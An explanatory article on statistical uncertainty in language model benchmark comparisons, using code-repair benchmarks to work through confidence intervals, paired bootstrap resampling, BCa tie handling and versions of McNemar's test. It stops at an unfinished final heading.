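# Statistical uncertainty in language model benchmark comparisons: bootstrap intervals, corrections for multiple comparisons and small sets of defects

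## Why can one model score higher than another by chance?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. Developers use benchmarks to rank models, usually by the share of items each model gets right. The items, whether 40 or 500, are chosen from many that would have served equally well. A different selection would have changed every model's score a little, sometimes enough to swap two models in the ranking. Statistical methods estimate how large these chance differences are likely to be, and so whether a model's lead is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

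Code repair is a useful field for studying these methods. The task is to fix a bug in an existing program, and automatic tests check whether the fix worked. The benchmarks tend to be small because real bugs take a lot of work to collect and reproduce.

### How a code-repair benchmark produces a score

Each item in such a benchmark is a defect, meaning one bug together with its tests. The best-known family, SWE-bench, takes its defects from bugs that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure. The model receives the original bug report and the code from before the fix, and it has to edit the files. Its edits are called a patch. The evaluators then run two groups of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the broken program and pass after the developers' fix. Tests in the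 second group pass both before and after that fix, and are used to detect patches that break working code. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

One of the defects comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A function called kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The test calls the function on that expression and checks that the answer equals 2*x/(x-1). A patch scores one if it passes the tests, even if it is still wrong, and zero otherwise. The model's repair rate is the share of defects that score one (SWE-bench calls this the resolve rate).

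The score also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it read files, run commands and submit a patch. OpenAI noted that its older model GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in one SWE-bench subset with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A comparison between two models therefore needs to use the same scaffold for both, because no statistical method can correct for a difference in scaffolds.

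The usual benchmarks vary widely in size. QuixBugs has 40 short programs, each with a defect on a single line. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014), in *Defects4J*, collected 357 real bugs from five Java projects. Version 2.0 of Defects4J has 835 active bugs, which are those that still reproduce on current versions of Java, and the maintainers now list 854. Researchers often use only part of the collection. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, kept only the bugs that sit inside a single function, which left 255 from version 1.2 and 228 from version 2.0. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 defects. SWE-bench Verified, the version that most developers came to report, has the 500 that professional programmers kept after screening. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the answers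 in training.

*Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) observes that many repair techniques are now close to perfect on QuixBugs, so it no longer separates strong systems. Papers still use sets of about its size, often as a secondary check on a larger result. *BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning aid for repair systems on all 835 defects of Defects4J. The aid added between 117 and 197 correct repairs, depending on the system and model. That is a gain of 14 to 24 percentage points, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. To check whether a model's memory of Defects4J had inflated the result, *BRIEF* repeated the trial on 41 newer Java bugs. One system went from 5 repairs to 8 and the other from 13 to 16. Each gain of three repairs is seven percentage points, which would be a respectable lead on a leaderboard, but a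 difference of three defects could also arise by chance.

### What chance does to a score

The same system can score differently depending on which test sentences are chosen. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, split 30,000 test sentences into 100 test sets of 300, drawing each set from across the whole collection, and scored one Spanish-to-English system on each set. The system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, ranged from 27% on some sets to 31% on others. Its score on all 30,000 sentences was 28.9%.

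Koehn then compared this system with a Danish-to-English one. The Spanish system led by two points on the full collection. On the hundred small sets, its lead was as large as four points, and on one set the Danish system led by 0.07 points. A researcher who had only that set would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order. Far more researchers would have ranked them correctly but badly misjudged the size of the lead.

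This kind of variation is item-sampling noise, which arises because the benchmark contains these items rather than others like them. Language models also add run-to-run noise. They choose their words partly at random, so the same model can write a good patch for a defect on one run and a bad one on the next. When each model attempts each defect once, its score includes both kinds of noise, and the two can't be separated using the score alone.

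### The standard error and the confidence interval

An invented comparison will serve to make the arithmetic concrete. Models A and B each attempt the same 40 defects once, in the same scaffold, with these results:

| | B fixes | B does not fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixes | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| A does not fix | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

A repaired 26 of 40 defects, a repair rate of 65%, and B repaired 18, a rate of 45%. The gap between their repair rates is 20 percentage points, which on most leaderboards would look like a different class of model, but it comes from a difference of eight defects.

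To judge how far luck could have moved these numbers, we need to know what they estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that set out the approach now in general use, assumes that a benchmark's questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. A model's true repair rate is its rate over that whole population, and its rate on the benchmark is an estimate of that true rate.

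The rest follows from the ones and zeros. Call the true repair rate p. A randomly drawn defect then scores 1 with probability p, at a distance of 1 − p from the average, and scores 0 with probability 1 − p, at a distance of p. The average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). That is the variance of one score. Averaging over n independent defects divides the variance by n, and taking the square root turns it back into the units of the score:

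standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the repair rate. We don't know the true p, so we use the observed rate instead. This gives √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points, for model A and about 7.9 for model B. With one attempt per defect, the formula already covers both run-to-run noise and item-sampling noise because, as Miller shows, their variances add.

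The average of many independent scores follows the bell-shaped normal distribution closely, a result known as the central limit theorem, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Hence the usual formula for a range around the score:

95% confidence interval = observed repair rate ± 1.96 × standard error

Model A's interval runs from about 50% to 80%, and model B's from about 30% to 60%. These intervals are very wide. On this evidence, A might fix anywhere from about half to four fifths of all such defects.

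The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If someone repeatedly drew a new benchmark of 40 defects and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true repair rate. Each computed interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, so the 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies inside it, although Koehn and many textbooks describe it that way.

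The interval's width depends mostly on the number of defects. The margins below are for a model that fixes half of them, where the interval is widest because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2.

| Benchmark | Defects | 95% margin on one score |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 | ±15.5 points |
| Defects4J 2.0, single-function bugs | 228 | ±6.5 points |
| Defects4J 1.2, single-function bugs | 255 | ±6.1 points |
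| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| Defects4J 2.0, all active bugs | 835 | ±3.4 points |
| SWE-bench, full set | 2,294 | ±2.0 points |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of defects, so halving it takes four times as many. Even with the 500 defects in SWE-bench Verified, a score near 80% has a margin of about three and a half points either way, which is large compared with recent progress. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on that benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, a gain of 30 defects.

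This reasoning assumes that defects are drawn at random, which is only loosely true of real benchmarks. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had programmers screen 1,699 defects, discarded 68.3% of them, kept as many as it could of the defects that take longest to fix, and filled the remaining places at random. The population behind such a set is hypothetical and consists of the defects that would have come through the same process. A confidence interval measures the chance variation from sampling that population, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the defects resemble those in a particular company's code.

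### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A confidence interval puts a range around a number. A significance test deals with a narrower question, whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the difference in front of us. It begins from the null hypothesis, the supposition that there is no difference to find. For two models, this means that their true repair rates are equal:

null hypothesis: p(A) = p(B)

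The p-value is the probability, calculated on that supposition, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one:

p-value = Pr( a gap at least as large as the observed gap, if p(A) = p(B) )

A small p-value means that equally good models would seldom produce a gap this large. The researcher chooses a significance level in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) explains that this threshold limits the rate of false positives. If two models are equally good, a valid test at the 0.05 level will declare a difference at most one time in twenty. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equal, because its calculation assumes that they are.

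The arithmetic is simpler for one model's score than for the gap between two. Suppose model A's true repair rate is 50%, so that each defect is a fair coin toss. The chance that A repairs 26 or more of 40 defects is then 4.0%. The chance of a result that lopsided in either direction, with 26 or more repairs or 26 or more failures, is 8.1%. At the 0.05 level, the result is therefore significant if the researcher set out to show that A is better than 50%, but not if the aim was to show that A is different from 50%. On a leaderboard nobody knows beforehand which of two models will lead, so the two-sided test is normally the right one. A's confidence interval, before rounding, starts at 50.2% and so just excludes 50%, while the exact two-sided test does not reject it. They disagree because the ±1.96 formula used for the interval is an approximation for large samples, and 40 defects is not a large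 sample.

These results do not yet show whether A is better than B. The overlap between the two models' intervals does not settle the question, because neither interval is for the difference between their scores, and the coin-toss calculation covered only A.

### How often researchers check

This concern predates large language models. In *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, Yeh (2000) asked whether a better result comes from a better technique or from luck, and found that many of the tests then common in language processing tended to miss real differences. Koehn's experiment followed four years later. Dror and colleagues reviewed the 180 experimental long papers at the field's main conference in 2017 and found a significance test in 63 of them. Of these, 21 did not name the test, and another six used one that did not suit their data.

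Miller's paper brought the same concern to the evaluation of language models, where, as Miller put it, a "highest number is best" mentality prevailed and developers printed the top score in bold without testing it for statistical significance. The formulas are classical, and much of the paper's value is in its simple recommendations to state how many questions the benchmark has and print the standard error in brackets under the score. In its running example, one of two fictional models leads on two of three benchmarks, but neither lead is statistically significant, including one of 3.1 points on a programming benchmark of 164 questions. The other model's 2.5-point lead on 5,000 mathematics questions is significant.

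*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count of current practice. Its 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is probably not exact, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately across the questionnaire as a whole, and the review did not cover software-engineering conferences, where much code-repair research appears. Still, the error would have to be very large for the true share to be adequate. The result does not show a decline from the 63 in 180 of 2017, because that survey included experimental papers of every kind.

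In proposed guidelines, the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to report confidence intervals, according to Arawjo (2026) in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, but such guidance often doesn't recommend a method for computing the intervals.

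## How does resampling the defects give a confidence interval?

The comparison of models A and B still lacks a confidence interval for the gap itself. The direct way to get one would be to collect many more sets of 40 defects, run both models on each set and measure how much the gap varies. Koehn could do something like this with 30,000 sentences, but the makers of a code-repair benchmark seldom have nearly that many spare defects. The bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods*, avoids this problem by drawing the new sets from the defects already collected.

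### The procedure

The starting point is a benchmark of N defects, with both models' results recorded for each one.

1. Draw N defects at random from the benchmark, putting each one back before drawing the next. These N draws make up a resample.
2. Compute the gap on the resample, counting a defect twice if it came up twice.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, say 10,000, and keep every gap.
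4. Sort the gaps and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of a 95% confidence interval, called the percentile interval.

Each drawn defect is returned to the set before the next draw, so a resample of 40 contains about 25 different defects on average. Some of them appear two or three times, and the other defects in the set don't appear at all. One resample might contain 14 defects that both models fix, 9 that only A fixes, 5 that only B fixes and 12 that neither fixes. A then has 23 repairs and B has 19, so the gap is 10 percentage points instead of the observed 20.

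Over 10,000 resamples, the middle 95% of the gaps run from 2.5 to 37.5 points. Both endpoints are multiples of 2.5 because one defect out of 40 is 2.5 points. In about 170 of the resamples, or 1.7%, B scores at least as high as A. The data therefore favour A, but they are compatible with a lead of anywhere from 1 to 15 defects out of 40.

### Why this imitates drawing a new benchmark

The gap would vary from one new benchmark to the next by an amount that depends on the whole population of defects, which nobody has. Efron's idea was to use the sample in place of the population. In the observed results, A alone fixes 27.5% of the defects, B alone fixes 7.5%, both fix 37.5% and neither fixes 27.5%. Drawing from the benchmark with replacement is the same as drawing from an infinite population with those shares. Without replacement, every resample would contain the same 40 defects in a different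 order.

Hesterberg, a statistician at Google, calls this the plug-in principle in the guide *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014). The principle is to replace something unknown with an estimate of it. The textbook standard error does this when it uses the observed repair rate in place of the true one. The bootstrap goes further and substitutes an estimate of the entire population.

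For a single repair rate, the two approaches give the same standard error. Efron used this case as the simplest example of the method and found that the variance of the resampled rate is the usual p(1 − p)/n, with the observed rate in place of p. Simulation is unnecessary there, but it is useful for quantities that have no convenient formula, such as the ratio of two repair rates or the median cost of a repair.

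The median was one of Efron's main test cases because the jackknife, an older resampling method that leaves out one observation at a time, misjudges the median's variance however large the sample. In 200 simulated samples of 13 numbers, the bootstrap's estimate of the median's typical error averaged 1.01, and the correct value was 0.95. But the individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.31, so a researcher with only one of those samples could easily have been wrong by a third.

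The resampled gaps centre on the observed gap of 20 points, whatever the true gap is. If these 40 defects happen to suit model A, they suit it in the resamples too. Hesterberg therefore warns against using the bootstrap to improve an estimate. Averaging 10,000 resampled gaps only returns the original 20 points with a little noise added. The 1.7% of resamples in which A fails to lead is not a p-value, because a p-value is calculated assuming a true gap of zero, while the resamples centre on 20 points. The other 98.3% is also not the probability that A is the better model.

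### Keeping both results attached to the defect

Each draw has to pick a whole defect, together with A's and B's results on it. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) uses the example of 20 HIV patients with blood counts from before and after a year of treatment. Each draw picks a patient and takes both counts. Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the data arose. The makers of a benchmark choose the defects, and every model is then tested on the same ones.

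Suppose a researcher instead resamples A's 40 results and, separately, B's 40 results. The resulting interval describes how the gap would vary if each model had its own set of 40 defects. The difference between the two procedures comes down to one term in a standard formula:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A and B are the two models' repair rates, and their covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much they rise and fall together. It is positive when the models tend to fix the same defects. A set with many easy defects then raises both rates, and much of the rise cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other to get the gap.

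For a single defect, the covariance is the share of defects that both models fix, minus the product of their repair rates. That is 15/40 − 0.65 × 0.45, or 0.0825. The two variances are 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Dividing by 40 and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap:

unpaired: √( (0.2275 + 0.2475) / 40 ) = 10.9 points

paired: √( (0.2275 + 0.2475 − 2 × 0.0825) / 40 ) = 8.8 points

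With the usual ±1.96 standard errors, the unpaired interval runs from about −1 to 41 points and the paired interval from 2.7 to 37.3. Both use the same 80 results, but only the paired interval excludes zero. The bootstrap interval, 2.5 to 37.5, is as close to the paired interval as it can be, because bootstrap differences come in steps of 2.5 points.

The benefit of pairing depends on how much the models' successes overlap. In every row below, A fixes 26 defects and B fixes 18.

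| Both fix | Only A fixes | Only B fixes | Neither fixes | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 7.6 to 32.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 2.7 to 37.3 |
| 12 | 14 | 6 | 8 | −1.0 to 41.0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 0 | −8.7 to 48.7 |

In the last row, the two models are good at different defects, so the covariance is negative and the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one, but the paired interval is still the right one to use. To tell these four cases apart, readers need the results for each defect, not only the leaderboard scores of 65% and 45%.

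### Why overlapping error bars are a poor test

The paired interval for the gap shows that the benchmark can only just separate A from B, even though their error bars overlap between 50% and 60%. Readers of a chart often compare models by checking whether the error bars overlap, and many would conclude from these bars that the benchmark can't separate the two.

The check fails because it demands too large a gap. Two separate 95% intervals clear each other only when the gap exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the standard errors:

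1.96 × (7.5 + 7.9) = 30 points

The errors of two unrelated scores partly offset each other, so the unpaired interval needs only the square root of the summed squares:

1.96 × √(7.5² + 7.9²) = 21 points

The paired interval excludes zero once the gap reaches about 17 points. The observed gap of 20 points is above that threshold, but below the second and far below the first. If two models are equally good, with equal standard errors and unrelated results, their bars will fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, whereas a test at the usual level would give a false positive 5% of the time. A reader who requires bars not to overlap will therefore miss many real differences. Bars that do not overlap are still good evidence of a difference, because the standard error of the gap can never exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors.

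Some readers make the opposite mistake and check whether B's score falls outside A's error bar, which treats B's score as if it had no error. If the models are equally good, with equal standard errors and independent results, this check produces a false difference about one time in six.

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of overlapping bars. It measures whether AI coding agents can write tests that tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Its strictest score is the share of 619 tasks on which an agent's tests reproduce the bug, accept every correct patch in a large pool and reject every incorrect one. Training a small model on a selected set of test-writing examples raised its score from 1.29% to 3.23%, or from 8 tasks to 20. The ±1.96 formula gives overlapping intervals of about 0.4% to 2.2% before training and 1.8% to 4.6% after. Lu and colleagues instead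 bootstrapped the gain, pairing the two models' results by task, and got an interval of 0.81 to 3.23 percentage points, which excludes zero.

### The studentized and BCa variants

Unlike the ±1.96 formula, the percentile interval always stays between 0% and 100%. For a model that fixes 38 of 40 defects, the formula gives an interval from 88% to 102%, while the percentile interval stops at 100%. But by Hesterberg's calculation for averages, the percentile interval corrects only about a third of the error from skewed data. It also tends to be too narrow when there are few defects.

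The studentized bootstrap, also called the bootstrap-t, deals with the fact that the standard error is itself an estimate and can go wrong together with the score. A model whose true repair rate is 90% may get a lucky set of defects and score 97%. The formula then gives it a smaller standard error as well, just when its score is furthest from the truth. To allow for this, the researcher computes a standard error for every resample and records how many of them the resampled gap lies from the observed one:

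t* = (resampled gap − observed gap) / standard error of the resampled gap

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* then replace the fixed −1.96 and 1.96:

lower end = observed gap − (97.5th percentile of t*) × standard error

upper end = observed gap − (2.5th percentile of t*) × standard error

The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval because it measures how far a sample can overshoot the true gap, and so how far the true gap might be below the observed one. Efron suggested in 1979 that a statistic scaled in this way might bootstrap better than a raw one. In Hesterberg's simulations with strongly skewed measurements, the studentized interval needed 101 observations before its error rate at each end came within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. The percentile interval needed 2,383 and the ordinary textbook interval almost 5,000. These figures are for averages of continuous measurements,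 so they don't show how many defects a benchmark needs, but the ranking of the methods is informative.

This method requires a standard error for every resample. If no formula gives one, the researcher has to bootstrap each resample as well, which can turn 10,000 resamples into millions. The method also fails on any resample in which the two models never disagree, because the standard error is then zero.

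The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, keeps the original list of resampled gaps but reads off different percentiles. DiCiccio and Efron give the rule:

adjusted percentile = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

Here z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper, and Φ gives the share of the standard normal distribution below a given value. The bias correction, z₀, is calculated from the share of resampled gaps that fall below the observed gap, and is zero if that share is half. The acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. If z₀ and a are both zero, the rule gives the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Otherwise, the percentiles can shift a lot. In one of DiCiccio and Efron's examples, a 90% interval for a measure of spread in 20 patients' blood counts ran from the 15.7th percentile to the 99.5th, while the simple method would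 have used the 5th and 95th.

In large samples, both variants are more accurate than the percentile interval and the ±1.96 formula, because their error in coverage at each end of the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. There is little skew to correct in the comparison of A and B, since the differences between the models are close to symmetrical around their average.

BCa can still go wrong on these data. Gaps on 40 defects move in steps of 2.5 points, so about 11% of the resampled gaps equal the observed 20 exactly, while about 44% are smaller and 44% larger. A program that counts only the gaps strictly below 20 will enter 44% into the formula, correct for a bias that does not exist, and use roughly the 1.2nd and 95.3rd percentiles. The interval becomes 0 to 35 points, and A's lead is no longer distinguishable from zero. The manual of the statistics program MedCalc suggests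 counting half of the ties as below, which restores the interval of 2.5 to 37.5 points.

Tools for testing language models now routinely offer BCa intervals. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a tool that provides both percentile and BCa intervals, and defines the bias correction by the proportion of resampled estimates below the original estimate. Anyone using such a tool on a small benchmark should check how it counts ties.

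### How many resamples are enough?

Textbooks write B for the number of resamples, a use unrelated to model B. Because the resamples are random, two people who analyse the same results can get slightly different intervals, and a larger B reduces that difference.

Mitra illustrates the percentile method with 1,000 resamples, a common choice, but that is too few for the comparison of A and B. The true 2.5th percentile of the resampled gaps is 2.5 points, but with 1,000 resamples about one analysis in ten would give a different lower end for the interval, usually 5 points and occasionally zero. With 10,000 resamples, this practically never happens.

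Hesterberg derives a more general standard. The share of resamples beyond the lower end should be 2.5%, and an error of a tenth of that, 0.25 percentage points, seems tolerable. For the simulation to stay within this margin 95% of the time, B must satisfy

1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / B) ≤ 0.0025

which gives a B of about 15,000. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline. Older advice that 1,000 would do dates from a time of much slower computers. On a benchmark the expensive part is running the models, and resampling the recorded results takes seconds at most.

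Increasing the number of resamples, B, brings the interval closer to the one that infinitely many resamples of the same 40 defects would give. For a gap between two repair rates, a computer can calculate that limiting interval exactly, and it is still 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points. Even a million resamples would not narrow it, because they contain no information about any other defects.

Drawing 400 defects at a time from the 40 makes the interval narrower. Hesterberg accepts this as a way to predict how precise a larger benchmark would be, but not as a way to compute an interval for the existing data, because only 40 defects have been collected.

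### Repeated runs are not extra defects

A team can make a similar mistake when it runs each model several times. Five runs on 40 defects give 200 results per model, and the team may resample them as if they came from 200 different defects. If a model's results hardly change from run to run, the second to fifth runs add almost no information about how it would do on other defects. The standard error is then less than half its proper size, too small by a factor of about √5.

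The remedy is to average the runs for each defect and then resample the defects. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. Their benchmark mixes coding tasks, including 50 from SWE-bench Verified, with search, reasoning and tool use, and they test whether a model improves when it may work for longer. For each task, they use one or more runs to estimate the model's chance of success under the shorter and the longer limit, and take the difference. They then bootstrap these differences. Extra runs make each difference more precise but don't add tasks to the sample.

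### Which defects does the interval describe?

Like the ±1.96 formula, the bootstrap assumes that the defects are independent draws from a larger population. Independence is doubtful when many defects come from the same project, since they may be similar in difficulty. Some people make the more basic objection that there is no sampling, and hence no sampling error, because benchmark makers pick the defects deliberately and every model attempts all of them.

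Item-sampling noise is irrelevant when a claim covers only the defects that were tested. Suppose a company has 40 outstanding bugs in its own product and wants as many of them fixed as possible. If A fixed 26 and B fixed 18, A did better on the only bugs the company is trying to learn about, though the results of another run might still differ.

The correction that Li and colleagues apply expresses this argument in mathematical form. They ran only a sample of the tasks in each source benchmark and wanted to know how the model would do on all of them. They therefore multiply the bootstrap standard error by

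√( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

where N is the number of tasks in the full benchmark and n the number they ran. In their worked example, which uses 189 of 1,909 search tasks, the factor is 0.95 and changes little. If they had run every task, it would be zero. Even on its own terms, zero would be too small when each task has just one run, because testing every task does not remove run-to-run noise.

Most people who consult a leaderboard want to know which model is better at repairing code, including code that isn't in the benchmark. The 40 defects are only a sample of the code they care about, even if the testers ran every one, so the confidence interval should include all of the item-sampling noise.

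The sample is still not random. Lu and colleagues began with 1,144 tasks and kept 619, removing those with unsuitable tests and those that were consistently easy for the models. They say that the remainder does not represent all such tasks. The tasks came from three earlier benchmarks, and each of the 10,000 bootstrap resamples contains 342 tasks from the first, 167 from the second and 110 from the third. This stratified bootstrap is appropriate when the mix of sources is part of the design. For the best system, which scored 9.21%, it gives an interval of 6.95% to 11.47%. The simple formula, which does not account for the sources, gives 6.93% to 11.49%. Stratifying made almost no difference, even though that system's score ranged from 2.73% on one source to 16.17% on another.

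Neither interval accounts for a systematic difference between the selected tasks and the ones a reader cares about, but this is a weak reason for leaving the interval out. A set of defects too unrepresentative to support an interval for the gap also can't support the claim that A is better at code repair in general, and a leaderboard that shows only the scores encourages readers to draw that conclusion.

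## How is a gap tested when both models attempt the same defects?

The 95% interval for A's lead over B just excludes zero. To get a p-value for pass/fail results on the same items, researchers usually use McNemar's test. The psychologist Quinn McNemar gave formulas for comparing two percentages from the same subjects in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). Machine learning researchers adopted the test much later. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) credits the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich with finding in 1998 that it was preferable to the ordinary test for a difference of proportions.

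### Why only the discordant defects count

A and B both fix 15 of the 40 defects and both fail on another 11. Those 26 defects add the same amount to each score, so they cancel out of the gap. All of A's lead comes from the 14 discordant defects, which exactly one model fixes. A alone fixes 11 of them and B alone fixes 3. Statisticians usually write b and c for these two counts and N for the number of defects:

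gap = (b − c) / N = (11 − 3) / 40 = 20 points

The null hypothesis simplifies in the same way. Each model's true repair rate has two parts:

p(A) = Pr(both fix it) + Pr(only A fixes it)

p(B) = Pr(both fix it) + Pr(only B fixes it)

Both rates share the first part, so they are equal exactly when the second parts are equal. A discordant defect is then as likely to be solved by A alone as by B alone.

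The test discards the 26 defects out of 40 on which the models tied. Kartsonaki and Cox (2020), in *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, acknowledge a long-standing unease about this, since a large number of ties looks like evidence that the two treatments are equivalent. Ties do affect the size of the gap. If A and B had split 14 discordant defects 11 to 3 on a benchmark of 400, A's lead would be 2 points instead of 20. But the test would give the same p-value, because the extra 360 ties don't favour either model. Reports should therefore give the gap and its interval alongside the p-value.

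### The exact test

If the models are equally good, the 14 discordant defects behave like 14 tosses of a fair coin, which can fall in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely ways. B gets none of the defects in 1 of these, one defect in 14, two in 91 and three in 364. That makes 470 ways for B to get three or fewer, a probability of 2.9%. The test is two-sided, so it also counts the 470 ways in which A gets three or fewer. The p-value is 940/16,384, or 5.7%.

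This is the exact McNemar test. For any counts b and c that differ,

exact p = 2 × [ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m) ] / 2ⁿ

where n = b + c, m is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k defects out of n. If b = c, the p-value is 1. Statisticians have several definitions of a two-sided exact p-value, and in other problems they can disagree. Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, proves that they agree here, because the distribution for a fair coin is symmetrical.

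The p-value depends heavily on how much the models' successes overlap. A lead of 26 repairs to 18 gives an exact p-value of 0.008 if the defects that only one model repaired split 8 to 0, 0.057 if they split 11 to 3, and 0.24 if they split 22 to 14.

The exact test needs at least six discordant defects to reach the 0.05 level, because five give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063, even when the same model repairs all of them. With the planning aid *BRIEF*, each of two systems repaired three more of 41 newer Java bugs than it had without the aid. Even if a system lost none of its earlier repairs, the split would be 3 to 0, which has a p-value of 0.25.

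### The chi-squared form, its correction and the mid-p version

Before computers, adding up binomial probabilities was tedious, and a normal approximation saved the work. Among n fair tosses, the number that go to A has a mean of n/2 and a variance of n/4. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the resulting standardised difference:

z = (b − n/2) / √(n/4) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Its square is McNemar's usual statistic, which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable):

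χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For A and B this is 64/14, or 4.57, and the p-value is 0.033.

The approximation replaces a distribution that moves in steps with a smooth curve. With 14 discordant defects, b − c can be 6, 8 or 10, but not 7 or 9. On the smooth curve, a difference of 8 corresponds to the stretch from 7 to 9, so the probability of "8 or more" should start at 7. In 1948 Allen Edwards proposed a continuity correction that does this:

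corrected χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

That gives 49/14, or 3.5, and a p-value of 0.061, close to the exact 0.057.

The mid-p version uses the exact coin-toss probabilities but counts only half the probability of the observed split, along with all of the more extreme ones. An 11–3 split in A's favour has a probability of 364/16,384, or 2.2%, and so does its mirror image. Taking half of each from the exact p-value gives

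mid-p = 0.057 − 0.022 = 0.035

At the 0.05 level, A's lead is therefore significant by the chi-squared and mid-p versions but not by the exact and corrected ones.

### Why the same data fall on both sides of 0.05

With 14 discordant defects, the exact p-value is 0.013 for a 12–2 split and 0.057 for an 11–3 split, so no cut-off gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. The exact test rejects the null hypothesis only at 12–2 or more uneven splits, which gives a rate of 1.3%. The chi-squared and mid-p versions also reject it at 11–3, which raises the rate to 5.7%.

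The number of discordant defects would vary between benchmarks. The rates below are for two equally good models tested at the 0.05 level.

| Discordant defects | False positives, exact test | False positives, chi-squared or mid-p |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 13 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 16 | 2.1% | 7.7% |

The exact test's false positive rate stays below 5% in every row, and would do so for any number of discordant defects, but it is usually well below the 5% the researcher was willing to accept. The chi-squared and mid-p versions exceed 5% in some rows and fall below it in others, so they rely on the average coming out near or below 5%. It mostly does, though no theorem guarantees it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the overall rate in 9,595 scenarios and found that it never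 exceeded 5% for mid-p and peaked at 5.4% for chi-squared.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version and advise against both the exact test and the continuity correction in any situation. Their advice against the exact test seems too strong for a researcher who has to guarantee a maximum error rate. The exact unconditional test offers the same guarantee and is less strict. It covers every result that all N pairs could have produced instead of fixing the number of discordant pairs, but it is much harder to compute, and few statistics programs include it. In one of the medical examples in their paper, where 22 discordant patients split 16 to 6, the unconditional test gives a p-value of 0.034 and the ordinary exact test gives 0.053.

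In practice, the version of the test often depends on the software's default settings. Fay runs R's standard McNemar function on a 9–2 split and gets a p-value of 0.070, because the function applies the continuity correction by default. Switching the correction off gives 0.035. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for comparing language models that uses the exact test below 25 discordant items and the corrected chi-squared test above that. Among recent evaluations, *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which tests a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version, while *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected one. According to *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, statisticians often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

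A researcher who tries all four versions and reports the smallest p-value has no guarantee on the error rate. The researcher should choose the version before seeing the results, and the paper should name it and report b and c so that readers can calculate the others. For A and B, the evidence is an 11–3 split under every version. It favours A, but not strongly, and the paper should not declare A the winner when the verdict depends on the formula.

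### A split verdict on 10,042 items

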